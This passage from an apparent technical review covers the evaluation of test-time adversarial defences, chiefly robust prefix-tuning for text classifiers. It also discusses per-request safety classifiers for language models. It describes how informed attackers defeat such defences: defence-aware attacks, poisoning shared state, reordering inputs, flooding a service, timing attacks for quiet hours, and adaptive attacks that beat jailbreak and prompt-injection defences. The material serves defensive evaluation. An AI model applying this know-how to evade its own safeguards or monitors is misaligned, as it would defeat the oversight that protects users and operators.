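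Recent image defences also treat inputs individually. *TAME* replaces a single adjusted prompt with a mixture of prompts, on the grounds that one prompt often can't handle a wide range of attacks. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) determines for each image whether to correct it and how strongly, and reports robust accuracy up to 46.5 points above the best earlier defence. A similar method could help a text service leave clean messages alone, but it would need testing on text, where attackers change whole characters and words.

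### Handling unreliable single inputs

Methods that keep learning from one input to the next face another problem at size one, because a single misleading input can push the model in a bad direction. Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023), in *REALM*, found that TENT soon predicted the same class for every image when it updated on one image at a time. EATA avoids this by skipping uncertain images, but it then learned from only about a fifth of the corrupted ImageNet photographs. REALM uses every image and gives the uncertain ones less weight. If an image's prediction has entropy *x*, its gradient gets a weight proportional to

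$$\left(1+\frac{x}{\lambda(2-\alpha)}\right)^{\alpha/2-1}$$

At the starting values for CIFAR-10, *α* = 0.15 and *λ* = 0.1, an image whose prediction has an entropy of 0.1 gets 67 percent of the weight of one with zero entropy, and an image with an entropy of 1 gets 18 percent. REALM then adjusts both values as it adapts the model. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it reached an average accuracy of 77.5 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for EATA and 67.3 percent without adaptation. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the corresponding figures were 37.8, 36.5 and 30.6 percent.

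REALM would do little for robust prefix-tuning. Weighting inputs matters when the model accumulates updates from different inputs, but robust prefix-tuning starts afresh with each batch. With one request per batch, the weight only changes the size of the optimiser's steps, and Adam would largely cancel that change. Low entropy is also a poor sign that an input is safe, because a successful attack can make the model confidently wrong.

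REALM also keeps its updated weights, so one user's request affects the next user's answer even at batch size one. Wang and colleagues compared how often to reset their adjusted vectors. Resetting after every image gave a robust accuracy of 49.92 percent on ImageNet and an average of 47.85 percent over ten other datasets. Resetting after every 32 images gave 51.62 and 44.50 percent, and never resetting gave 0.48 and 3.79 percent. They recommend resetting after every image, because an attacker could otherwise poison the vectors for later users.

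### Which remedies make requests independent

The table compares the remedies by what they add and by whether one user's request can still affect another's answer. The last column ignores rounding.

| Remedy | What it adds | Evidence | Independent of other requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static mean, one request per prefix | One stored vector per layer | Five text attacks on one dataset | Yes |
| Static mean, shared prefix | One stored vector per layer | The same | No, the prefix links them |
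| Mixed mean | Stored statistics and a weight *N* | Corrupted images | Only with one request |
| Batch median | A different batch statistic | Malicious images in a batch | No |
| Stored training examples | Ten more inputs per request | One mild attack on images | Yes, with one request per batch |
| Views of one input, with resets | 16 to 64 versions of the input | Attacks on images | Yes |
| Separate parameters in a shared batch | One small vector or prefix per request | No attack tests | Yes, if the loss is separate too |
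| REALM | A weight for each input | Corrupted images | No, it carries state forward |

A defence can have similar accuracy at every batch size even if its predictions depend on the other sentences in the batch, because gains and losses on individual sentences may cancel. With a static mean, batch sizes of one and four differ by only five correct sentences out of 1,821, but the evaluator still has to run the test with different neighbours.

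For a text classifier like Yang and Liu's, a static mean with one request per prefix is the best-supported starting point. It is the only remedy in the table with results on text attacks, and it needs the least computation. Views of the input might help against VIPER, where the static mean is weakest, but this is a guess from results on images.

### Testing the repaired defence

A repair changes the objective for every input, so the evaluator has to rerun the clean test set and all the attacks. A team that reran only the trigger attack after adding the static mean would have recorded a gain of 270 sentences and missed a loss of 68 under VIPER. The team can reuse the attacked texts if they were generated against the undefended classifier. On SST-2, six test sets of 1,821 sentences each require 10,926 short optimisations at batch size one.

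The evaluator should use development data to choose between remedies, and decide beforehand how large a loss under any one attack is acceptable. Someone who tries five remedies on the test set and reports the best one will overstate its accuracy. Without a paired test, small losses are also easy to miss: near 40 percent accuracy on SST-2, the unpaired standard error of a difference is about 1.6 points, so a true loss of 2 points would often look like chance.

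## Testing on mixed inputs and against attackers who know the defence

In the main tests of robust prefix-tuning, either every sentence in a test set carries the same attack or none does. This helps the defence because the evaluator can tune the optimiser to that one attack, and because each batch is full of inputs that need a similar correction. A live service mostly receives ordinary messages with an occasional attack, and its operator doesn't know in advance which are which. The attacker may also have read about the defence and prepared for it.

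### Mixed inputs at batch size one

Yang and Liu tested mixed inputs from SST-2 at batch size one. One test set combined clean and TextBugger sentences, and the other combined universal-trigger and TextBugger sentences. They used the same optimiser settings, fixed in advance, for every sentence. For comparison, they also report the accuracy with settings tuned separately for each kind of input.

| Test set | No extra prefix (%) | Fixed settings (%) | Separately tuned settings (%) |
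|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and TextBugger | 60.65 | 69.71 | 74.66 |
| Trigger and TextBugger | 18.12 | 70.04 | 71.28 |

The separately tuned figures depend on knowing, before classifying a sentence, whether and how someone has attacked it. No real service has this information, so the last column is best read as an upper limit. With fixed settings, the defence achieves about 98 percent of the possible improvement on the two attacks, but only 65 percent on the mixture with clean sentences.

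The figures without the extra prefix are too high for ordinary prefix-tuning, which gets 5.05 percent right under the trigger and 8.84 percent under TextBugger. No mixture of the two could reach 18.12 percent. An adversarially trained prefix fits much better, since it scores 87.37 percent under the trigger at batch size one. If the two halves of the test set are equal, a TextBugger accuracy of about 55 percent would give the 71.28 percent in the table. The gains therefore seem to be improvements on adversarial training, and they don't show how an ordinary prefix would do with fixed settings.

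Accuracy on clean sentences may also have fallen, but the table doesn't report it separately. At batch size one, the answer to a TextBugger sentence doesn't depend on the rest of the test set. If Yang and Liu used the same fixed settings for both mixtures, the TextBugger halves would have had the same accuracy, and the small difference between 69.71 and 70.04 would mean that the classifier did slightly worse on clean sentences than on triggered ones. With separate tuning, it does about 7 points better on clean sentences than on triggered ones, so fixed settings would probably have lowered clean accuracy by several points. This doesn't follow if the settings differed between the mixtures. Evaluators can avoid the uncertainty by reporting the accuracy of each half.

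Clean accuracy matters so much because attacks are usually rare. Suppose 1 percent of messages carry a TextBugger attack and the defence raises accuracy on them from 8.84 to 46.73 percent, as it does for an ordinary prefix at batch size one. A loss of 0.38 points on the other 99 percent would cancel the gain in overall accuracy. That loss is seven sentences in the SST-2 test set, far too few to detect in an unpaired comparison. A service that knows about the loss may still accept it if mistakes on attacked messages do more harm than ordinary mistakes.

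### Mixed inputs in a shared batch

If the defence uses batches larger than one, the evaluator should let the number of attacked inputs in each batch vary at random instead of fixing it. If 1 percent of messages are attacks and a batch holds 100, about 37 percent of batches contain no attack, another 37 percent contain one, and the rest contain more. The defence has to work in all of these cases, and results from batches where half the inputs are attacked are weak evidence of how it performs on the most common batches, those with one attack or none.

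In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) tested image classifiers on streams with different shares of attacked images. Their method, SAFER, makes several altered views of each image and gives more weight to views whose features agree with the rest. It drops the view that agrees least. This is often the attacked original, because SAFER blurs or filters every other view in some way.

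SAFER calculates the agreement over the whole batch, so all the images share one set of weights. If a batch contains 99 clean images and one attacked image, the clean images will largely determine how much weight the attacked original gets. The calculation also standardises each feature with the batch's mean and standard deviation, so it fails on a single image, as centring does. An optional extension compares each image with its own views, so images in the same batch can be treated differently, but it still uses the whole batch to set the weights among the altered views. Koziak and Guo prepared their attacks on a separate model and leave defence-aware attacks to future work.

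### Scoring errors that inflate robust accuracy

Some defences look robust because of how the evaluator handles inputs on which the attack failed or was unnecessary. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks on image classifiers, returns the original image if it finds no successful change or if the model already misclassifies the image. Croce and colleagues point out that when the undefended model is adversarially trained, most of the "attacked" images in a transfer test are therefore clean. For one of the nine defences they tested, accuracy was 60.9 percent on AutoAttack's output but 52.2 percent when they transferred the most damaging version of every image. The undefended model scored 53.9 percent, so the defence, which had appeared to add 7 points, lowered accuracy by 1.7.

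The same can happen with text, because PWWS fails to change the label of 303 of the 1,821 SST-2 sentences and an attack program might save these sentences unaltered. The evaluator should save the most damaging version of each sentence instead. This matters more for an adversarially trained prefix, because the attack fails on more sentences.

*ReACT-CLIP* describes a related error, which it calls label leakage. Suppose the undefended model mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog. An attack that uses the true label pushes the image further from "cat". A defence that reverses such pushes can overshoot and move the image into the right class, so the evaluator credits the defence with restoring a correct answer that the undefended model never gave. *ReACT-CLIP* avoids this by attacking only images that the undefended model classifies correctly.

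Higher accuracy on attacked inputs than on clean ones is a warning sign. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) presents a defence for the image classifier CLIP that averages 80.94 percent on attacked images across 13 datasets, while CLIP without a defence averages 62.57 percent on clean ones. Su and Balogh explain that their method can exploit a flaw in attacks that aim for any wrong label, and they report that the method still beats earlier defences once they remove the flaw. Yang and Liu's results don't show this sign, because the defended classifier is always less accurate under attack than on clean text.

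### Who controls the batch

Anyone testing a batch-dependent defence has to decide which inputs the attacker controls. Croce and colleagues consider one attacker who can change a single image in a batch and another who can change every image. Chen and colleagues also consider the order in which inputs arrive. The table applies these cases to a service that labels customer messages and keeps no state between requests.

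| The attacker controls | Shared defence batch | Defence batch of one |
|---|---|---|
| One message | May change its label and shift the correction for others | May change only that message's label |
| Several messages | May steer the correction for everyone in the batch | May change only those messages' labels |
| The whole batch | Decides the batch mean and the correction | Each message still meets the defence alone |
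| The order of arrival | Decides which messages share a correction | No effect |

An attacker can control several messages by opening several accounts. Wu, Jia and colleagues showed that controlling 5 percent of a batch can be enough to force errors on other people's images. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly what else is in the batch. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) covers five adaptation methods in batches of 200. It varies the mixture of inputs while preparing the attack, so that the attack works in many different batches. It also measures how much the attack disturbs the spread of the model's confidence, which indicates whether a monitoring system would notice it.

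Earlier messages can still affect a defence that processes one request at a time if it carries state between requests. An evaluator of such a system should let the attacker send a long series of messages before the victim's message arrives.

Some attackers see only labels, some see probabilities, and some have the model and the details of the defence. A defence can appear robust merely because it hides information from the attacker. One of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested makes the classifier more confident in whatever label it already predicts, which disrupts attacks that rely on probabilities. Its designers reported 79.2 percent robust accuracy, but an attack that used only the predicted labels reduced this to 66.6 percent, the same as for the undefended model.

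### How image defences did against informed attackers

In 2021 and 2022, two groups retested image defences with attacks designed against each one. Robust accuracy fell sharply in most cases. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the same model's accuracy without the defence.

| Defence | Underlying model and dataset | Earlier or standard attack (%) | Strongest retest (%) | No defence (%) |
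|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENT | Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 80.10 | 58.40 | 57.30 |
| RMC | Ordinary, MNIST | 97.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| RMC | Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 77.90 | 39.60 | 44.30 |
| Closed-loop control | Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Mao and colleagues | Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |

The results for DENT and RMC come from Chen and colleagues, and the others from Croce and colleagues. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

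A defence that adapts to its inputs is harder to attack than a static model, because every change to the inputs also changes the model. Write *U′* for the attacked inputs and Γ(*U′*) for the model that the defence produces from them. The attacker wants to find

$$\max_{U'}\;L\big(\Gamma(U'),\,U'\big)$$

where *L* measures how badly the adapted model does. An attack tool made for static models ignores the first *U′*. Chen and colleagues instead look for inputs that fool a whole family of adapted models at once, expecting such inputs to fool the model that the service ends up with too. Their attacker can run a copy of the defence but doesn't know its random choices.

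### DENT and the order of inputs

DENT adapts a classifier during use to make its predictions more confident. In the first row of the table, applying AutoAttack directly to the defended classifier left a robust accuracy of 80.10 percent. Chen and colleagues then attacked the static model and tested the resulting images on the defended one. Accuracy fell to 61.70 percent with AutoAttack's images and 58.40 percent with images chosen to produce confident errors. Attacks that also simulated the adaptation did not lower accuracy further.

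This simple attack works because DENT can only reinforce a confident error. AutoAttack stops once the label is wrong, which can leave an image near the decision boundary, where a small adjustment restores the correct label. PWWS also stops when the label flips, so the published accuracies of robust prefix-tuning under PWWS may be too high for the same reason. An evaluator could test this without simulating the defence by letting the attack continue past the first wrong label, under the same limits on the text's meaning and grammar.

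Chen and colleagues combined DENT with seven adversarially trained models. Under the strongest attack, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

In another test, the attacker chose the order of the inputs by collecting up to 256 images, sorting them by label and sending them in batches. Accuracy fell to 51.80 percent for the model from the table, and all seven models scored 2.5 to 7.7 points lower with DENT than without it. This is probably because DENT's loss rewards a varied mix of predicted classes in each batch, which is the wrong target when a batch contains only a few classes.

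In robust prefix-tuning, sorting the test inputs by label could change the batch mean and determine which sentences share an extra prefix. SST-2 has only two labels, so most sorted batches would contain a single class. Yang and Liu don't report a test on sorted inputs.

### RMC and single inputs

Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) handles one input at a time. It finds the 1,024 most similar images in a collection of clean and attacked training images, briefly trains the model on them, and then classifies the input. It keeps the updated model for the next input.

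RMC handles one input at a time, but it was still vulnerable to an attacker who knew the defence. On MNIST with an ordinary base model, its accuracy fell from 97.70 percent under AutoAttack to 0.50 percent against this attacker. With an adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10, accuracy was lower with RMC than without it. The attacker didn't see RMC's actual state and used a separate simulation of it. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, with similar results.

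A defence can also survive one informed attack and fail under another, so testing only one can make it look more robust than it is. Chen and colleagues tried a method that trains a new model on labelled training images and the unlabelled attacked images. On MNIST, it kept 96.81 percent accuracy against an attack that targeted only the most recent adapted model. Against an attack on all the adapted models so far, it kept 79.37 percent when the attacker maximised the average damage across those models, and 6.17 percent when the attacker maximised the damage to whichever model was hardest to fool.

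### Retraining with fresh randomness

Chen and colleagues also found a defence that did better than its static counterpart. After the attacked inputs arrive, the service adversarially trains a new model from scratch, using random choices the attacker could not have known. The attacker prepared by attacking ten models trained in the same way with other random choices. The new model still reached 94.27 percent accuracy on MNIST, compared with 86.61 percent for a fixed model, and 54.12 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.29 percent.

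The gain seems to come from keeping the random choices secret, so in principle the method would work for a single input. But no service can train a model from scratch for each message. Because prefixes are small, a version that needs less computation might keep a pool of secretly trained prefixes and pick one at random. An attacker who could send many messages might gradually learn what fools the whole pool, so this version would need its own test.

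Robust prefix-tuning always starts its extra prefix from zero and makes no random choices when optimising it. At batch size one, an attacker who has the model, the trained prefix and the defence's settings can therefore calculate the defended answer to a message before sending it, apart from rounding differences. In a shared batch, the attacker would also have to guess the other messages, so processing requests separately makes the defence more predictable, even though it protects users from one another.

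### Nine image defences

The nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested all did worse than their designers had reported. Five used an adversarially trained model, and none improved on it. The other four added some robustness to models that had little or none, but Croce and colleagues note in their conference slides that it was less than adversarial training provides. The best of these four reached 33.7 percent, down from a reported 69.71 percent.

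Yang and Liu cite closed-loop control, one of the nine, as the model for robust prefix-tuning. Both methods use PCA to describe normal activations and run a few steps of gradient descent to bring unusual activations closer to normal. Closed-loop control adds its corrections directly to the activations at each layer, whereas robust prefix-tuning changes them through prefix vectors.

The designers of closed-loop control reported about 50 percent robust accuracy when the attacker could change each colour value by at most 2 out of 255. Croce and colleagues trained their own copy, because no trained model was available, and measured 34.5 percent under a transfer attack. They then built an attack that took the defence's corrections into account, which reduced accuracy to 9.5 percent. A stronger version reduced it to 5.6 percent.

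The designers had argued that an informed attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to keep the corrections close to zero, and because calculating gradients through the whole optimisation would be too hard. Croce and colleagues reject both arguments. A defence can make large corrections and still give the wrong answer, and their attack needed only a rough approximation of the gradient.

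Both arguments would also fail for robust prefix-tuning. An attacker who knows the kept directions can look for a text that produces a wrong label and a short remainder, which would leave the defence little to correct. Such texts may be hard to find, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. The collapse of closed-loop control is therefore a strong reason to test robust prefix-tuning, but we can't use it to predict how far the accuracy would fall.

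*PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) later applied the same underlying idea to language models, replacing the slow optimisation with a formula for the correction. The formula makes the defence faster, but it is also easier for an attacker to take into account than a series of optimiser steps.

The defence by Mao and colleagues takes its comparison images from the same attacked batch. Croce and colleagues retested it with batches of 50 and found that its accuracy was 4.5 points higher than the static model's under a transfer attack. When the attack took the defence into account, accuracy dropped to 58.4 percent, one point below the static model's.

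They then checked whether the attacker had an unfair advantage, since an attacker who changes the whole batch also changes the comparison images. In a second version of the test, they kept the comparison images separate and hidden from the attacker. This should have helped the defence, but its gain under the transfer attack disappeared, so the original gain may have depended on the other images also being attacked. A service that handled one image at a time and compared it with a stored set of clean images would resemble the second version and might get no benefit.

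### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Attackers who know how a defence works have also defeated many recent defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) covers 12 defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and reports that attacks adapted to each one succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

Some defences do better against attackers that adapt to them. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tests a defence against instructions hidden in untrusted text. The defence stopped 94 percent of a fixed set of attacks and 87 percent of attacks by a second language model that adapted to it. The interval around the 87 percent figure runs from 70 to 95 percent, so the true drop could be negligible or large. The successful attacks changed the task or the format of the answer but didn't gain control of the system.

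Research on test-time defences for CLIP still relies heavily on transfer attacks. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), which presents one such defence, acknowledges that attacks designed for test-time defences can get around them. *Beyond False Stability* justifies transfer attacks by assuming that attackers have the public model but don't know about the defence. This assumption is reasonable for someone who reuses an existing attack, but less reasonable when a service runs a published defence, because a determined attacker could guess which one it uses. Su and Balogh do test attacks that exploit knowledge of the defence, and report that some robustness remains, more than with other test-time defences.

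Text classifiers have had even less of this kind of testing. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) surveys defences that clean an input with a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step. Three of the four it discusses protect text classifiers. None had been tested against an attacker who took the cleaning step into account.

### Testing robust prefix-tuning against an informed attacker

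None of Yang and Liu's five attacks takes the extra prefix into account, and neither their slides nor their April 2022 blog post mentions a defence-aware test. As of December 2026, no later test of this kind appears to have been published. The robust accuracies for batches of one, including those with a static mean, therefore measure robustness only against attackers who don't know about the defence.

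Croce and colleagues recommend starting with transfer attacks, then trying attacks that need only the system's outputs, and finally gradient-based attacks tailored to the defence. The second step is easy to set up for a text classifier because PWWS needs only output probabilities and can be run directly on the defended classifier. A new search for universal triggers against the defended classifier is also worthwhile, because the triggers in Yang and Liu's tests were not chosen to work despite the correction.

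These tests take much more computation than reusing saved texts. If PWWS tries ten replacements for each of 20 words, it makes at least 200 queries per sentence. At 10 optimiser steps per query, that is 2,000 steps for one sentence and about 3.6 million for the SST-2 test set. A random sample of 500 sentences would reduce the total to a million steps, with a standard error of about 2.2 points at an accuracy of 50 percent. That sample is large enough to detect a fall like the one from 34.5 to 5.6 percent, but not a loss of 2 or 3 points.

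The attacker in these tests should know the model, the trained prefix, the projection matrices, any static mean and the optimiser's settings. The evaluator should also run an equally strong attack on an adversarially trained prefix with no test-time defence, and compare the results. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell whether the extra prefix adds anything beyond adversarial training.

The informed attack should also do at least as much damage as the transfer attack. If it does less, it is probably faulty. Croce and colleagues found this pattern in the original evaluations of two of the nine defences, including the one by Mao and colleagues. In both cases, a better attack lowered the defence's accuracy below that of the static model.

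## Testing under the response times of a language-model service

The tests so far let the defence take as long as it needs. A live service has to answer within a time limit, which restricts how many requests the defence can wait for. An evaluator can work out from the traffic which batch sizes a service will produce and test those.

### From a time limit to a batch size

Suppose requests arrive at an average rate of *r* per second and the server waits until it has *B* of them. After the first request, *B* − 1 more have to arrive. The last one doesn't wait at all, so the mean wait over the batch is half the first request's wait:

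$$\text{wait of the first request}=\frac{B-1}{r}\qquad\text{mean wait}=\frac{B-1}{2r}$$

When requests arrive at ten per second and are processed in batches of four, the first request in each batch waits an average of 0.3 seconds for the batch to fill, and the mean wait across all four requests is 0.15 seconds. At one request every two seconds, these waits rise to 6 and 3 seconds. A customer might not notice the shorter waits but would notice the longer ones.

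If the service has to answer within *L* seconds and the batch takes *s* seconds to run, the first request can wait for at most *L* − *s*. On average, this allows

$$B\le 1+r(L-s)$$

With a limit of 0.5 seconds and a running time of 0.1 seconds, the formula allows batches of up to five requests when ten arrive per second, but only single requests when one arrives every two seconds. The running time also changes with *B*, so engineers have to measure it at each batch size.

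The formula overestimates the usable batch size because it uses averages. If requests arrive independently at ten per second, the number that arrive in 0.4 seconds follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. A batch of five needs at least four more requests to arrive in that time, which happens in only about 57 percent of cases. To meet the limit for 95 percent of batches, the service can use batches of at most two.

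### What a timeout does in quiet periods

With dynamic batching, a timeout of *W* seconds limits these waits. The chance that a batch holds only one request is then

$$e^{-rW}$$

The table gives results for a timeout of 0.2 seconds and a maximum batch size of four. It assumes the server is free whenever a batch is ready. If the server is busy, requests collect in the queue and the batches are larger.

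| Requests per second | Batches with one request (%) | Requests answered alone (%) | Requests in batches of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 82 | under 0.1 |
| 2 | 67 | 48 | 2 |
| 10 | 14 | 5 | 46 |
| 100 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | over 99.9 |

Even at ten requests per second, one message in twenty is processed in a batch of one. A longer timeout helps little at night. If one request arrives every two seconds, the server would have to wait about 6 seconds to bring batches of one below 5 percent.

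If every message carried a universal trigger, robust prefix-tuning's accuracy on SST-2, averaged over batch sizes, would be about 85 percent at ten requests per second and about 75 percent at one request every two seconds. (This assumes that accuracy for batches of three, which Yang and Liu did not test, falls between the accuracies for batches of two and four.) If most of a service's daily traffic arrives at busy times, its daily average would be close to the higher figure. But an attacker can wait for a quiet hour or guess when one will occur, so any service with a timeout needs a test at batch size one.

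### Throughput and response time

Throughput is the number of requests a system completes per second, and response time is how long one request takes from arrival to answer. A large batch can improve throughput but lengthen response time.

The only published timings for robust prefix-tuning measure throughput. Yang and Liu give the total GPU time for each test set under adaptive batching. Besides SST-2 and AG's News, they used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The last two columns are calculated from the totals.

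| Dataset | Test items | Total without the defence (minutes) | Total with it (minutes) | Per item without it (ms) | Per item with it (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 10 | 33 |
| AG's News | 7,600 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 9 | 51 |
| SNLI | 10,000 | 0.7 | 6.5 | 4 | 39 |

The defence multiplies the total time by about 3 on SST-2, 5 on AG's News and 9 on SNLI. These ratios are rough because the totals have only one decimal place. On SST-2, for example, the true ratio could be from 2.7 to 4.2.

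The 33 milliseconds per SST-2 sentence is the time for a whole batch divided by the number of sentences in it, not a response time. A batch of 100 sentences would take about 3.3 seconds, and all 100 answers would arrive at the end. A sentence processed alone would get its answer sooner than that, but would probably take longer than 33 milliseconds because most of the card would be idle.

At batch size one, the delay for a short text depends mainly on how many layers the card has to run one after another, so counting layers gives a rough estimate. The undefended model runs 24. The loss uses only the bottom three, so an efficient program could take each optimiser step by running those three forwards and then backwards. Ten steps would take 60 layer runs and the final prediction another 24, for a total of 84, or 3.5 times as many as the undefended model. A program that ran all 24 layers forwards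 at every step would need 294, about 12 times as many as the undefended model. Both ratios could be higher in practice, because a backward run can take longer than a forward one. Since the delay depends so much on how the program is written, a service can't infer its response time from another team's code.

Yang and Liu call the extra test time negligible next to the time for adversarial training. This is true of their experiments, but the defence runs on every request, whereas training happens only once. On SST-2, adversarial training took 1,400 more graphics-card minutes than ordinary prefix-tuning. The defence adds 23 milliseconds per sentence, so it takes up the same amount of time after about 3.6 million sentences. A service with ten requests per second would reach that number in just over four days. Adversarial training is not a substitute for the defence, though, because on its own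 it gave no protection against the trigger on SST-2.

### Waiting for a busy card

Even a service that never waits to fill a batch can make requests wait for the card. Suppose the server handles one request at a time, each takes *s* seconds, and requests arrive independently. The card is busy for a share *ρ* = *rs* of the time, and by a standard result in queueing theory the mean wait before a request starts is

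$$\frac{\rho s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

If ten requests arrive per second and each takes 50 milliseconds to run, the card is busy half the time and the mean wait is 25 milliseconds. If a defence raises the running time to 90 milliseconds, the card is busy 90 percent of the time and the mean wait becomes 405 milliseconds. The defence adds only 40 milliseconds of work per request, but the mean response time rises from 75 to 495 milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per request, the queue would grow without limit. A service can reduce the load on the card by processing several requests together, each with its own extra prefix, so that the defence batch size stays at one.

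An evaluator should measure response times under load, on the service's own hardware, from a request's arrival to its answer. The slow cases matter more than the mean. Long texts take longer to process, and when the server pads a batch to a common length, one long text also slows down the others. The first request after a restart may wait while the program loads, and a burst of requests creates a queue. Evaluators usually report the 95th and 99th percentiles with the median. One pass through SST-2 leaves only about 18 sentences above the 99th percentile, so the evaluator should repeat the pass several times.

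### What image defences cost

The nine image defences that Croce and colleagues retested multiplied inference time by 2, 4, 8, 40, 46, 59, 176, 407 and 518. If an undefended model answered in 10 milliseconds, the median defence would take almost half a second and the slowest more than 5 seconds. Closed-loop control, on which robust prefix-tuning is modelled, took 59 times as long as the undefended classifier. Croce and colleagues caution that these ratios depend on the network, the hardware and how well the code is optimised.

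The extra time often did little to improve robustness. The slowest defence kept only 3.7 percent accuracy under the attack by Croce and colleagues, who argue that such delays call into question whether these defences are practical.

### Tests in which the clock keeps running

Most evaluations wait for a method to finish before giving it the next batch. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) instead sends images at a constant rate to 15 test-time adaptation methods. TENT took three times as long as the gap between batches, so it could adapt to only every third batch, and its most recently adapted model classified the rest. A method that cleans images with a diffusion model took 810 times as long as the gap.

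The rankings changed when the stream no longer paused for each method to finish. The average error of SAR, a more cautious 2023 relative of TENT, rose from 56.2 to 63.4 percent. SHOT, an older and faster method, went from 59.9 to 59.1 percent and overtook SAR.

Falling behind on requests is more serious for a defence than for an adaptation method. Robust prefix-tuning keeps nothing from earlier batches, so a service that skips it must use the undefended classifier. If the defence kept up with half the requests at batch size one, accuracy under the trigger on SST-2 would be the average of 73.09 percent with the defence and 5.05 percent without it, or about 39 percent. An attacker could cause this by flooding the service with requests. Making the excess requests wait would keep them protected, but some would then miss the time limit.

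In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) set their time limits in milliseconds, so that a slow model doesn't get an easier test. They ran nine adaptation methods under 16 time constraints on 15 kinds of image corruption. One method was the most accurate on ten of the corruptions when there was no time limit, but it came first in only 29 of the 240 timed comparisons.

In the strictest test with hard deadlines, a new batch arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, about as long as the unadapted model needs to process one. ETA, a variant of EATA, processed only 41 percent of the batches. It classified 45.6 percent of the images in those batches correctly, but its accuracy was 18.7 percent when missed images were counted as wrong. AdaBN, which only recomputes batch-normalisation statistics, processed 97 percent of the batches and classified 31.7 percent of their images correctly, so its accuracy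 with missed images counted as wrong was 30.8 percent.

Sreeram and colleagues also separate the delay before a prediction from the delay after it. TENT, ETA and the other four methods that compute gradients delayed the current prediction by only about 1 millisecond, because they predict first and update afterwards. The update then blocked the next batch for 56 to 154 milliseconds. Robust prefix-tuning has to fit the extra prefix before it predicts, so a request must wait for the whole fit even if no other request arrives for the next hour.

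For services where a late answer still has some value, they multiply accuracy by a factor that falls as the delay grows:

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+d/(T-\lambda)}$$

Here *λ* is the normal response time, *d* is the extra delay, and *T* is the total time at which an answer loses half its value. Suppose the undefended classifier needs 20 milliseconds, the defended one needs 70, and *T* is 100. Then *κ* is 0.62, and the defence scores 57 on clean SST-2 sentences and 45 under the trigger at batch size one, compared with 92 and 5 for the undefended classifier. The defence is then worthwhile only if at least about 47 percent of messages carry a trigger. This threshold seems far too strict for a security measure, because it weighs a 50-millisecond delay on ordinary messages against wrong labels on attacked ones. It would be more sensible to count a slow answer as wrong only if it misses the service's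 actual time limit.

Neither protocol fully fits a batch-dependent defence. Both deliver images in ready-made batches (64 images each in the main tests by Sreeram and colleagues), so neither measures the time a server would spend collecting requests into a batch. An evaluator should send individual requests at realistic intervals and let the server form the batches.

Sreeram and colleagues recommend methods that still help if they are stopped early. Robust prefix-tuning can stop after any step, because it starts from the undefended classifier and so always has an answer. But if the server stopped it whenever time ran short, the number of steps would depend on the load, and one user's traffic could weaken another user's protection. Running a fixed number of steps avoids this.

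### Safeguards that judge one exchange

Many current safeguards for language models don't depend on other requests. For example, according to Anthropic, its Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 models run classifiers on every user request and can pass requests in areas such as offensive cybersecurity to an Opus model. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) described checks on every request when Fable 5 came out in June 2026.

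*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how such a system can work. Its classifier reads the user's prompt and then checks the reply a few tokens at a time while the model is writing it. These groups of tokens all come from one conversation, so they contain no other user's text. Reading the prompt and reply together helps because some attackers ask the model to use code words that look harmless on their own.

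Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so Cunningham and colleagues use a small one first and send only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In an early version, about 10 percent of traffic went to the larger classifier. The final version replaces the small classifier with a simple calculation on the model's activations. This version needs about a fortieth of the computation that their original single classifier did, and it flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an undefended model's.

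A two-stage design makes some requests slower than others. Suppose the small classifier takes 20 milliseconds and the larger one adds 60 for a tenth of requests. The mean is 26 milliseconds, but one request in ten takes 80. The published overhead figures aren't enough to work out how long users wait. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the previous generation, estimates overhead from the number of tokens each classifier reads and writes. This measures computation, but the delay also depends on whether the classifier runs before the model or alongside it.

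*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents two open models for different time limits. The 0.8-billion-parameter model checks every request where speed and memory matter most. The 4-billion-parameter model is for services that can accept more delay to catch more ambiguous or adversarial prompts.

According to their documentation, all these safeguards have a defence batch of one, even if the server runs many requests together. Other requests should then affect a result only through rounding differences, which Kadadekar found can change a refusal but rarely do. An operator should still test the same prompt alongside different requests in the server's batch, because a programming error could make a safeguard behave differently from its documentation.

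### Monitors that need a collection of prompts

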